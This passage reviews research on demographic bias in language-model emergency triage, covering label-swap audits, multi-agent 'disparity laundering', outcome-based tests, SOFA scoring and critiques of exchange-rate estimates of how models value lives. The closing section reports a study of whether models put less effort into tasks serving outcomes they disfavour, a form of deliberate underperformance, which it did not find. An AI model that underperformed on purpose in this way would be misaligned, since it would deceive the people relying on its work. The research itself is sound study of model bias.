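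Comparing the added lines with one another deals with this problem. The table shows how adding each line to the case changed the answers of the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Added detail | Less urgent | More urgent | Net move towards less urgent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | +1.7 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | +2.0 |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | +9.4 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | −8.2 |
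| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | +17.6 |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% | −13.1 |

Adding the label "Black" changed 19% of the answers and adding "White" changed 16%, but the net effects of the two labels differed by only one child out of 352, so the 19% figure alone doesn't show serious racial bias. Language and housing did affect the answers. The model rated children who needed an interpreter as more urgent than English speakers, and the gap between homeless children and those with stable homes was over 30 points. A nurse might reasonably be more careful with a child whose parents she can't question, but that reason didn't apply here because the clinical description was the same and the prompt had ruled out language as a factor.

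Aljohani and colleagues then tested a version of Qwen that they had trained further on triage cases that nurses had labeled by urgency. The gap between English speakers and children who needed an interpreter shrank from 17.6 points to 0.9. Neither a larger model nor one trained on medical text was reliably more stable, so a hospital would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

### Teams of models

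Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct one another. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Disparity Laundering*, using five models and 120 real emergency cases. For each model, five copies assigned an urgency level alone, then read some of the others' answers over two rounds. A last step used their final answers to choose one level. They tried four arrangements, which differed in which copies read which answers.

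Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" altered the urgency level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. Most of these changes made the Black version more urgent than the White version. The split was 99 to 11 in Llama and 63 to 26 in Phi-4, which had the fewest changes. Random changes would have split about evenly. But each model's 1,440 readings came from the same 120 cases, so a few cases could account for many of the changes.

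After discussion, the version with a Black patient was still rated more urgent on average in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Of the 60 repeat runs, 57 had a gap in that direction and the other three had no gap. The gaps were small, at most 0.07 of a triage level, which is equivalent to moving seven patients in 100 up one level.

Voting among copies of a model can correct one copy's mistake, but not a bias that all the copies share. In one case, three of the five copies put the Black version of the patient a full level above the white version. The other two had given both versions the same level, but adopted the majority's position after one discussion. Wang and colleagues call the result *disparity laundering*, because the final record looks like a neutral consensus and contains no reference to race.

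Instructing the final step to be fair, or hiding race from it, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the copies' scores already included the difference. Asking every copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the file at the start eliminates the gap because the two versions become identical, and it barely affected accuracy. Where race adds no clinical information, removing it is the obvious solution, though proxies for race may remain in the file.

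Wang and colleagues argue that seeing Black patients sooner can do harm, though it might seem harmless or even fair, because emergency departments have limited staff and unnecessary tests and admissions can hurt the people who get them.

### When changing the sex changes the diagnosis

All these tests assume that swapping the label doesn't change the patient's clinical need, but for sex it sometimes does. Wong's headache test ran each patient description 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 25-year-old men to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and 25-year-old women in 6.7%. The rates were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65, each model sent men and women there at the same rate.

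The models' decisions reflected a real medical pattern. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension is raised pressure around the brain without a tumour or other visible cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, mostly affects women of childbearing age, and is often managed outside hospital. Wong argues that the models favoured this diagnosis for young women but gave more weight to a tumour, the more frightening possibility, for men.

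The likely diagnosis accounts for part of the gap between men and women. Claude mentioned intracranial hypertension in every answer about a 25-year-old of either sex, but its answers about the men differed in that 96.7% also mentioned a possible tumour or similar mass. Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women and still sent none of them to the emergency room. The models therefore also seem to have treated similar lists of possible diagnoses as more or less urgent depending on the patient's sex.

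Whether this is bias depends on the accepted criterion. If it is the symptom, the models applied it unequally. If it is the danger of waiting, and young women are in less danger, giving them lower priority could be a correct use of the same criterion. Wong rejects that defence because intracranial hypertension can permanently damage sight, so both sexes need prompt investigation. But Wong had no clinicians' judgements to compare with the models' answers, and many of the doctor's appointments the models recommended for women were urgent. Patient outcomes would be a better guide to which rate was right.

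Chest pain raises the same problem on a larger scale. It produced the most lopsided results in EQUITRIAGE, with DeepSeek giving the female version the less urgent level 91 times and the male version 10 times. A model might be using the fact that men have more heart attacks than women of the same age. If so, its gap in urgency should narrow in later life, as the difference in risk does. Heart attack risk is therefore a weak defence of Gemini, whose gap widened with age, at least across all complaints together.

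Researchers differ in how they handle clinical differences between groups. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease, but kept headaches and chest pain. Lee and colleagues assumed that sex should make no difference because the Emergency Severity Index has no separate rules for men and women, though they acknowledged that it can matter clinically. Age is even harder to handle because a heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in a resting 60-year-old. Changing only the age in a file can therefore turn healthy measurements into signs of illness.

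When swapping the patient's group, an experimenter can often make the comparison fair by keeping the danger the same as well as the symptoms. In the headache case, the file could state that a scan has ruled out a tumour and that an eye examination shows an immediate threat to the patient's sight. If the model still sent men to the emergency room more often, differences in the likely diagnosis between men and women would no longer justify much of the difference in treatment.

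### Why different studies find different favourites

The studies of race agree more than the studies of sex. Omar et al. and Wang et al. found that models rated Black patients as more urgent, and several of the models Lee et al. tested did the same. Aljohani et al. found almost no difference in how Qwen2.5-7B triaged Black and white children. None of these studies found the general tendency to treat Black patients as less urgent that one would expect from research on human triage.

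Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, may have overcorrected. Models may also associate being Black with poorer past care and a higher chance of serious illness. Both explanations are plausible, and the swap studies can't separate them. Testing the same model before and after its safety training would help distinguish them.

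Differences in training data may explain some of the disagreement over sex. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a model to reproduce the triage decisions recorded in more than 140,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux. The model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to rate a case as less severe when the patient was a woman. The figure was 2.2 points with American records. Retraining the model on files without the patient's sex removed the gap. A model trained to reproduce nurses' decisions can be expected to reproduce their biases, while a general chatbot has learned from many other sources. But the extra training Aljohani and colleagues gave Qwen shows that learning from records does not always introduce a bias.

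Wording can also reverse the direction of the effect. A plain label such as "Black" or "unhoused" has mostly raised urgency. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which stigmatising language pushed models towards less aggressive treatment, and more of it had a larger effect. Real notes contain both kinds of wording, so a model could move the same patient up the queue if the doctor writes "unhoused" and down if the doctor writes "keeps turning up".

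These studies also used different models, sets of complaints and measures, so a disagreement between two of them rarely has a single cause. Lee and colleagues and Young and Matthews used cases from the same Boston hospital but had no model in common. One study found that some models favoured women, while the other found that some disadvantaged them.

### How few studies test the weight

Almost none of this evidence addresses whether models give the same clinical finding different weight in different groups. The studies hold the clinical findings fixed, change the patient's group label, and average the result over many cases. This method can detect a constant shift in priority between groups, but it can't show whether a dangerous finding raises a Black patient's priority as much as a white patient's.

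Aljohani and colleagues added findings that should make any case more urgent, to check that their models weren't ignoring all added text. Adding "actively seizing on arrival" raised the urgency level assigned by the standard Qwen model in 85.8% of cases and by the further-trained version in all of them. Adding severe pain raised it in 63.9% of cases for the standard model and 89.8% for the further-trained one. They added these findings without any racial or social label, so the results don't show whether a finding counts as much in one group as in another. They could have tested this by adding each finding to two copies of the same file, one labelled Black and the other white.

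That comparison needs four versions of each case: with and without the finding, for each group. If U is the urgency score, with higher numbers more urgent, then

difference in weight = [U(finding, white) − U(no finding, white)] − [U(finding, Black) − U(no finding, Black)]

Suppose severe pain raises the model's average urgency score from 2.0 to 2.8 for white patients and from 2.2 to 2.7 for Black patients. Without severe pain, the model rates Black patients 0.2 points more urgent, but severe pain raises their score by 0.3 points less. A study of only mild cases would report a bias in favour of Black patients, and a study of only severe cases would report a small bias against them.

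Young and Matthews provide a rough check by splitting their results by the urgency level nurses had originally assigned. Among the sickest patients, Gemini gave the female version the less urgent level 75 times and the male version 37 times, a ratio of 2.03 compared with 1.34 overall. The higher ratio may mean that severe illness counts for less in women, but most of the disadvantage could be a constant shift across all urgency levels. Subtracting the male count from the female count leaves a difference of about 2.4 per 100 pairs among the sickest patients, compared with 1.7 overall.

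Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) come closest to a purpose-built design in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. They wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness and varied both the description of the patient and the clinical detail. Crossing the two is the right structure. Measuring whether the same finding gets different weight in different groups also requires clinical changes that raise or lower the patient's need by a known amount.

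A five-level scale can produce a false result even in a well-designed test. Suppose a model rates Black patients at level 2 and comparable white patients at level 3, then puts everyone at level 1 when a seizure is added. The seizure moves white patients two levels and Black patients one, so under the formula it counts for less in Black patients, even though they could not have moved any further. Researchers can reduce this problem by using findings that leave patients near the middle of the scale, or by asking the model for a score from 0 to 100.

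## Tests against patient records with known outcomes

Changing a detail in a patient's file can show that the detail affects a model's answer, but not whether it makes the answer better or worse. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that, for some of the details they added, clinicians would have to judge whether the model had responded sensibly or shown bias. Old hospital records offer another way to judge, because they include what happened next. Suppose Ms Reed and Ms Lane arrived at the emergency department in equally serious condition, and six hours later Reed was in intensive care and Lane had gone home. A model that puts Reed first has picked the patient who turned out to need more care. If it switches to Lane once Reed's file mentions a psychiatric history, the detail has made its answer worse.

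### Frequent visitors and psychiatric patients

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. They took emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and paired patients whose initial severity was similar. Three open-source language models predicted which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and which should get care first. Before the researchers added any social or demographic details, all three models identified the higher-risk patient at rates well above chance.

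The researchers then added details such as age, substance use, mental health history and patterns of emergency visits. Frequent visits and past psychiatric emergencies had some of the strongest effects, making the models more likely to pass over patients who were at higher risk. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarises what appears to be the same study, and lists homelessness, age and substance use as further causes of harmful changes in priority. Race, language and insurance did not cause such changes, so a hospital that tested these models only for racial bias would have missed the problem.

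Jarrett concludes that wording matters, but UT Southwestern's examples change more than the wording. One compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient is much more likely to have an infection or an overdose. If a model gives that patient lower priority, the extra facts hardly justify it, since they point to more danger. But a fair test of stigmatising language would keep the facts the same, for example by comparing "17 visits in 12 months" with "a frequent flyer, 17 visits in 12 months".

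The result of such a test also depends on which patient's file gets the added detail. Suppose a model picks the sicker patient in 70% of pairs, and a note about frequent visits lowers any patient's log-odds of being ranked first by 0.4. Adding the note to the sicker patient's file lowers the model's accuracy to 61%. Adding it to the other patient's file raises accuracy to 78%, but for a bad reason. An experimenter who did both equally often would find an average accuracy of 69% and might call the note harmless. The 61% is the more relevant figure because it shows the effect on frequent visitors who are seriously ill.

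Adding a detail to a file also doesn't show whether the patient's real history would make the model more accurate. Among patients at the same triage level, frequent visitors might deteriorate less often, and a model that gave them lower priority could then become more accurate overall. Testing this requires measuring the model's accuracy with and without each patient's true visit count. Even if the count improved accuracy, a hospital might want the model to ignore it, because missing an emergency usually does far more harm than an unnecessary examination.

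### Learning from nurses' decisions

Records also contain staff's decisions, which are a different standard from outcomes. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* used only these decisions. This is the Bordeaux study in which women were slightly more likely than otherwise identical men to get a less severe rating. The researchers trained their model on half of the records and tested it on the other half, where its agreement with the recorded triage levels was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Studies have reported agreement of 0.61 to 0.81 between human triage staff. A second model then rewrote each file to change the patient's sex.

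Because the first model had learned to copy past decisions, its response to the change is evidence of bias in those decisions. Changing the sex altered 8.4% of the Bordeaux predictions, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving the net gap of 1.1 percentage points. The gap was clearest at the middle level of urgency. It came mainly from cases that female nurses had triaged and was close to zero for male nurses. This suggests the model had learned it from the nurses' decisions rather than from its earlier training, although male nurses had handled only about 22% of the cases.

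Rewriting the notes may itself have affected the predictions. When the researchers changed the sex in the written notes but not in the sex field, the predictions became more urgent in both directions, with a net shift of 10.3 points when they changed men to women and 12.3 points when they changed women to men. A real effect of sex should reverse when the change is reversed, so most of this shift probably came from the rewriting or from the contradiction between the notes and the sex field. If that disturbance was equally large in both directions, the effect of sex was about 1 point, close to the main result. The researchers could make this estimate only because they tested both directions.

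Without outcomes, the study can't show whether the nurses were wrong to give women lower priority. It could also miss some bias, because a nurse who took a woman's pain less seriously might have written a milder description of it, which stays in the notes when "she" is changed to "he". The researchers propose asking clinicians to triage the notes again without knowing the patient's sex, and linking the cases to patients' outcomes.

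### When the criterion is wrong

A model can also be unfair when it applies the same accepted criterion to every patient, if that criterion is badly measured. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the healthcare program mentioned earlier, which used cost as a measure of illness. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a scheme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The program did not use race, so a counterfactual swap of race would have found no direct effect.

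The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. At the score that qualified patients for the scheme, Black patients therefore had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses could miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also checked test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Black patients were sicker at the same score by these measures too.

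When the researchers trained two new programs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under the one that predicted costs and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic illness. Their best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which would not have been available when the prediction was made, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The Emergency Severity Index could have a weakness similar to that of the cost-predicting program, since it partly depends on how many tests and treatments a patient will probably need. If staff order fewer tests for one group, an accurate prediction of tests will understate that group's needs.

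The SOFA organ-failure score, which many American triage plans use to estimate survival, raises a similar concern. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals. They report deaths under three states' triage plans, which divide the scores at different points. Combining the three gives death rates for narrower bands:

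| SOFA score | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12–14 | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| 15 or more | 68.6% | 60.6% |

At most scores, Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same score, though they were more likely to die at scores between 9 and 11, possibly by chance. One likely reason for the overall pattern is that SOFA measures kidney function by the level of creatinine, a substance in the blood, which is higher on average in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same kidney score, but more likely to die than white patients with the same score for blood platelets.

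Age also matters, because the Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* compared predicted and actual deaths among patients on life support. In the group used to develop its new score, SOFA predicted that 23.6% of Black patients would die, and 20.5% did. Adding age lowered the prediction to 22.7%. For white patients, it raised the prediction from 22.9% to 24.6%, closer to the actual 25.9%. Banning any use of age, as Germany's former section 5c did, could therefore make survival estimates less accurate for both groups and put Black patients at a disadvantage.

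The evidence on SOFA is mixed. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores overestimated deaths in every ethnic group, most noticeably among Black and Hispanic patients. But *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, a study of COVID-19 patients, found that Black patients had 1.09 times the odds of death of white patients after adjustment for SOFA, age and other factors. The plausible range was 0.77 to 1.54, so the study could not rule out a difference in either direction.

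Specialists published a revised score, SOFA-2, in October 2025. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested it on 64,015 intensive-care patients in Boston. When they compared patients who died with patients who survived, the score was higher for the patient who died 79% of the time among Black patients and 77% among white patients, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between predicted and actual death rates also differed only modestly between the recorded racial groups. They needed to check this separately because a score can rank patients well within each group and still overestimate one group's risk. Age was the larger problem, as the score ranked patients correctly 85% of the time among those aged 18 to 44 and 72% among those aged 75 and over.

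Suppose a language model ranks patients by the original SOFA score, as the hospital instructed. A counterfactual swap finds no effect of race, and each clinical finding counts the same for every patient. Reed could still lose the bed to a white patient whose real chance of survival is slightly worse. A model that lowered its estimate of Reed's risk because she is Black might be more accurate, but it would fail the swap test and create the legal problems that come with using race. A better measure of kidney function would avoid that conflict.

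### What treatment and testing do to the records

Outcomes depend partly on the care patients received. If a nurse rightly sends a man with chest pain straight to a heart specialist and he recovers, his record shows no deterioration, and a model that would have made him wait appears to have been right. If staff treated white patients sooner and so prevented some emergencies, the records would make white patients' needs look smaller than they were. But if the test uses admission to intensive care as the outcome, and staff admitted white patients more readily, the records would make those needs look larger.

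Decisions to limit treatment can distort death rates too. In the data from Miller and colleagues, 94.4% of Black patients' stays involved full treatment, compared with 90.3% of white patients' stays. The others had do-not-resuscitate orders or similar limits, which make death more likely at any given score. The racial difference remained among patients receiving full treatment. Ellen and colleagues did not account for treatment limits, and these may explain some of SOFA-2's poor performance in older patients.

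Missing information can be as misleading as a biased outcome. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied conventional statistical models that flagged the 20% of emergency patients most likely to need admission to hospital. Adding laboratory results helped the models flag more of the patients who needed admission overall. But among patients who had no results yet, the updated model flagged only 4.2% of those who later needed admission, while a model retrained without laboratory data flagged 18.8%. Records from a second hospital gave almost the same result.

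Sicker patients were more likely to have had tests, so patients without results tended to look healthier. The share of patients with results also differed by race. If staff are slower to test one group, a model can give that group lower priority without using race, and its overall accuracy can improve as it does so. Siddappa and colleagues recovered most or all of the lost cases by setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without results.

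### Why average outcomes mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed an *outcome test* for discrimination. If a bank lends only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants, its Black borrowers should repay more often than its white ones. In triage, if Black patients have to be sicker than white patients to get a monitored bed, the Black patients who get one should deteriorate more often than the white patients who do.

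*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why the outcome test can fail. Let R be a patient's risk of deteriorating and t the lowest risk at which the hospital gives a bed to someone in that patient's group. Discrimination means that t differs between groups. The outcome test compares each group's average R among patients above t, and that average depends on how far above t they are. This problem is called *infra-marginality*. The table shows two hypothetical hospitals, each with 200 white and 200 Black patients.

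| Hospital and group | Patients' risk of deteriorating | Who gets a bed | Bed patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, white | 100 at 60%, 100 at 2% | The 100 at 60% | 60% |
| First, Black | 100 at 30%, 100 at 2% | The 100 at 30% | 30% |
| Second, white | 100 at 60%, 100 at 20% | All 200 | 40% |
| Second, Black | 100 at 40%, 100 at 20% | The 100 at 40% | 40% |

The first hospital gives a bed to anyone with a risk of at least 20%, whatever their race. Among the patients given beds, Black patients deteriorate half as often as white patients, so the outcome test wrongly indicates that the hospital favours Black patients. The second hospital gives beds to white patients at 20% risk but refuses them to Black patients at the same risk. The outcome test does not detect this bias, because the Black and white patients given beds deteriorate at the same average rate.

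*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a stricter version that reports discrimination only if a group is less likely to get the benefit and its members who do get it have a higher outcome rate. This test would find no discrimination at the first hospital, where both groups get beds equally often. It would also miss the discrimination at the second, since the outcome rates there are equal. A positive result is reliable if one group's share of patients steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases.

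That condition can fail when risk is more spread out in one group than in the other. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find illegal goods in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures could arise whether officers applied a lower threshold to the first group or to the second. Hospitals could easily face this problem, because if Black patients have had fewer tests than white patients, estimates of their risk will tend to cluster more closely around the average.

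Infra-marginality also affects an estimate by Miller and colleagues of how many Black patients SOFA would wrongly exclude. They estimated that this would happen in 2,601 of 16,688 stays in a severe shortage, under a plan that gives top priority to scores below 6. To get this figure, they raised the cut-off for Black patients until those who qualified had the same average odds of death as the white patients who did, which took two points. This adjustment equalized the average risk among patients who qualified rather than the risk at the cut-off.

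The 2,601 stays are those of Black patients who scored 6 or 7, and 9.4% of these patients died. Among white patients, 11.1% of those with the same scores died, and 16.6% of those who scored 8 died. At that rate of increase, the gap in death rates between Black and white patients equals about half a SOFA point, before adjusting for differences between hospitals. SOFA probably puts some Black patients behind white patients who are more likely to die, but many of the 2,601 probably had a worse chance of survival than the white patients just inside the cut-off.

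## How forced choices, option order and names create apparent preferences

Researchers can check a model's ranking against hospital records. But many of the most striking claims about which lives models favour come from hypothetical questions with no right answer, where the wording, the permitted answers and the order of the options can all change the result. The best-known claims are about *exchange rates*, the number of lives in one group that a model's choices imply are worth one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues reported in February 2025 that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

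### From choices to ratios

Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of outcomes, each with some number of people from one country saved from terminal illness, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B", and they never asked it how many Americans one Japanese person is worth. They generally asked each question ten times and ran every pair in both orders.

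They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a score that is higher the more often the model picks that outcome over others. The scores have to predict the choices through this formula:

Pr(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function, which turns a gap of 0 into a 50% chance and a gap of 1 into 84%. Finally, they fitted a curve to each country's scores, where N is the number of people saved:

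U(N) = a ln N + b

The logarithm means that going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The slope *a* measures how much the model responds to numbers, and *b* is the country's starting level. They dropped groups whose scores did not fit such a curve well. If Japan and the United States have the same slope, the ratio is

American lives per Japanese life = exp((b_Japan − b_US) ÷ a)

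Dividing by the slope and then taking the exponential can turn a modest preference into an enormous ratio. Suppose the gap in *b* is 0.46 and the square root in the first formula equals 1. When the numbers of lives are equal, the model saves the Japanese group 68% of the time. The ratio then depends entirely on the slope:

| Slope *a* | Model saves the Japanese group, equal numbers | Model saves ten people over one from the same country | American lives per Japanese life |
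|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 59% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 68% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 88% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 68% | 99% | 1.6 |

Much of the second-row model's exchange rate of ten to one comes from how little it responds to the number of people saved, so the ratio overstates its national prejudice. The model would save one American over ten Americans 32% of the time. Either fault would disqualify it from triage, but the ratio combines them. The 66% choice rate that Gandhi and Balas found for Black patients would correspond to an exchange rate of about 8 to 1 with a slope of 0.2 and 1.5 to 1 with a slope of 1.

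A small slope magnifies small errors in the same way. If the estimated gap in *b* is off by 0.1, the ratio is off by a factor of 1.1 at a slope of 1 and 2.7 at a slope of 0.1. One critic who reran the code found such an error in the fitted scores, which ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. The paper's lead author replied that noisy data will sometimes swap nearby amounts, and that testing every pair usually puts the amounts in the right order.

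When two countries have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on the number of lives. If the slope is 0.20 for Japan and 0.25 for the United States, with the same gap of 0.46, one Japanese life is worth 6.3 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth 251 American lives, or 2.5 each.

### Race, sex and immigration status

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer, extended the method to race, sex and immigration status and ran it on the newer models of October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. GPT-5 valued the other racial groups almost equally but white people only a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results similar to GPT-5's. All the models favoured women over men, though usually by less than they favoured other races over white people. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued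 a man about two thirds as much as a woman, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating races and sexes equally. A follow-up by Arctotherium (2025) also reported discrimination by political affiliation.

Gandhi and Balas found a racial result in the same direction using a different question and analysis, so the direction probably isn't an artifact of curve-fitting. But both experiments forced the model to choose, and the size of the ratios is much less certain. Arctotherium reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as much as immigration enforcement agents. With a slope of 0.2, a model would have a ratio that large if it saved the immigrants 96% of the time at equal numbers, but a ratio of only about 600 if it saved them 90% of the time.

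The immigration results also show that labels matter. Haiku ranked "undocumented immigrants" first, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans, and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two terms cover largely the same people, so no single value for those people can explain both results. Haiku was evidently responding to the tone of the phrase, or to what it suggests about who would use it. A hospital file that used "undocumented immigrant" would therefore get a different answer from one that used "illegal alien". The same may be true to a lesser degree of "white" and "Black", which also carry associations from the text that models learned from.

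### Making the deaths explicit

The critic who reran the code also changed the prompt. In the original, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and the other that 500 Muslims are. The new version added to each option that the other group dies. If the model already understood that it could save only one group, the addition should have made no difference. Instead, most of GPT-4o's preference disappeared:

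| Exchange rate | Published | Rerun, original wording | Rerun, deaths stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

According to the critic, the model was judging which piece of news it would rather hear. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is plainly good. The same news about someone in the United States is more mixed, because malaria is rare there and a case might mean an outbreak. So someone could prefer the Nigerian news while valuing both lives equally.

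The paper's lead author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world, but that a choice between two groups of patients makes it clear enough that only one will be saved. The author also said that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so hearing of a case reveals little about a country, and that adding "who would otherwise die" to the prompt had left the ratios much the same. These are reasonable answers to the malaria example, but they don't explain why spelling out the deaths cut the American ratio from 6.2 to 1.7.

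A steeper slope might explain the smaller ratio. The reworded prompt puts both numbers in both options, which could make the model's choices depend more on how many people die. That would steepen the slope and shrink the ratio even if the effect of nationality stayed the same. Publishing *a* and *b* for each wording would show whether this happened. Nigeria was still above Japan, and Japan above the United States, though ratios this close to 1 could be partly noise.

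Mazeika and colleagues tested their method against changes of language, punctuation, option labels and phrasing, and found that the utilities from different versions correlated strongly. This supports the ratios less than it seems to, because the outcomes in their main set range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Two sets of scores that agree across that range will correlate strongly even if the gap between Japan and the United States is half as large in one of them. Their examples of rephrasing also changed only the verb, such as "prefer" to "select", and didn't say what would happen to the other group.

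The lead author also reported that letting the model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and compared the two sets of answers to people's quick and considered judgements. The paper as published that February contains no figures for this. If the effect is general, a hospital could simply require the model to reason first. But step-by-step reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women worse, so a hospital would have to test the model in the mode it planned to use.

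### Allowing the model to have no preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the forced choice had created the ranking of countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders, three times each. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 scored 0.50. When they removed that option, leaving a four-point scale, a ranking appeared.

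They conclude that GPT-4o values lives equally when it is free to do so. The result could also mean that the model has learned that equality is the acceptable answer, and may give it whenever it can but still favor the same countries when forced to choose. Similarly, many of the kidney-survey participants who tossed a coin would probably have picked the more popular patient if forced. If the four-point ranking were pure noise, it would change from run to run, and the countries near the top would not resemble those in the original experiment.

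Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their result doesn't show what GPT-4o would do with unequal numbers. An experimenter could offer the neutral answer and ask about ten Americans and nine Japanese people, then ten and eight, and so on. A model that values lives equally should choose the ten Americans each time. A model that answered "No preference" at ten against five would be avoiding the question, even though choosing the larger group would save five more people.

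The right version of the test depends on how the hospital uses the model's answer. If the hospital holds a lottery whenever the model answers "no preference", a preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose never affects a patient. If the software accepts only "A" or "B", the forced-choice result is the relevant one, even if the question seems artificial.

Models other than GPT-4o also often give neutral answers. Another paper titled *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of those answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. Forced choices would have turned all these neutral answers into apparent preferences.

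They then checked whether these rankings matched the models' choices in concrete dilemmas, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When both sets of questions forced a choice, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and values were ranked only by the comparisons where the model took a side. The preferences a model expresses when it can stay neutral therefore seem more informative than those it gives when forced to choose. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few decisions remained to produce a reliable ranking.

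The same could happen in a triage test. If a model answers "equal" in 95% of 1,000 ties, only 50 choices remain, and even an unbiased model could split those anywhere from 36% to 64% by chance. Testers should also count "depends" separately from "equal", because "depends" may mean that the model needs more information, such as a blood test. That answer is sensible if the file is vague, but it fails to follow instructions if the file says that the patients are clinically identical.

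### Do the rankings affect other behaviour?

A model might show a coherent ranking only when asked for its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings also affect other tasks. They first used the choices of seven models to fit each model's ranking of outcomes, including lives saved by country and religion. The rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

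Blind judges, also language models, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the models did not noticeably try harder for the outcomes they had preferred. The test could detect an effect, because telling a model that the competition was important and that it had to perform well raised the win rate to 76.8%, and attaching the prize to a harmful cause lowered it to 40.5%.

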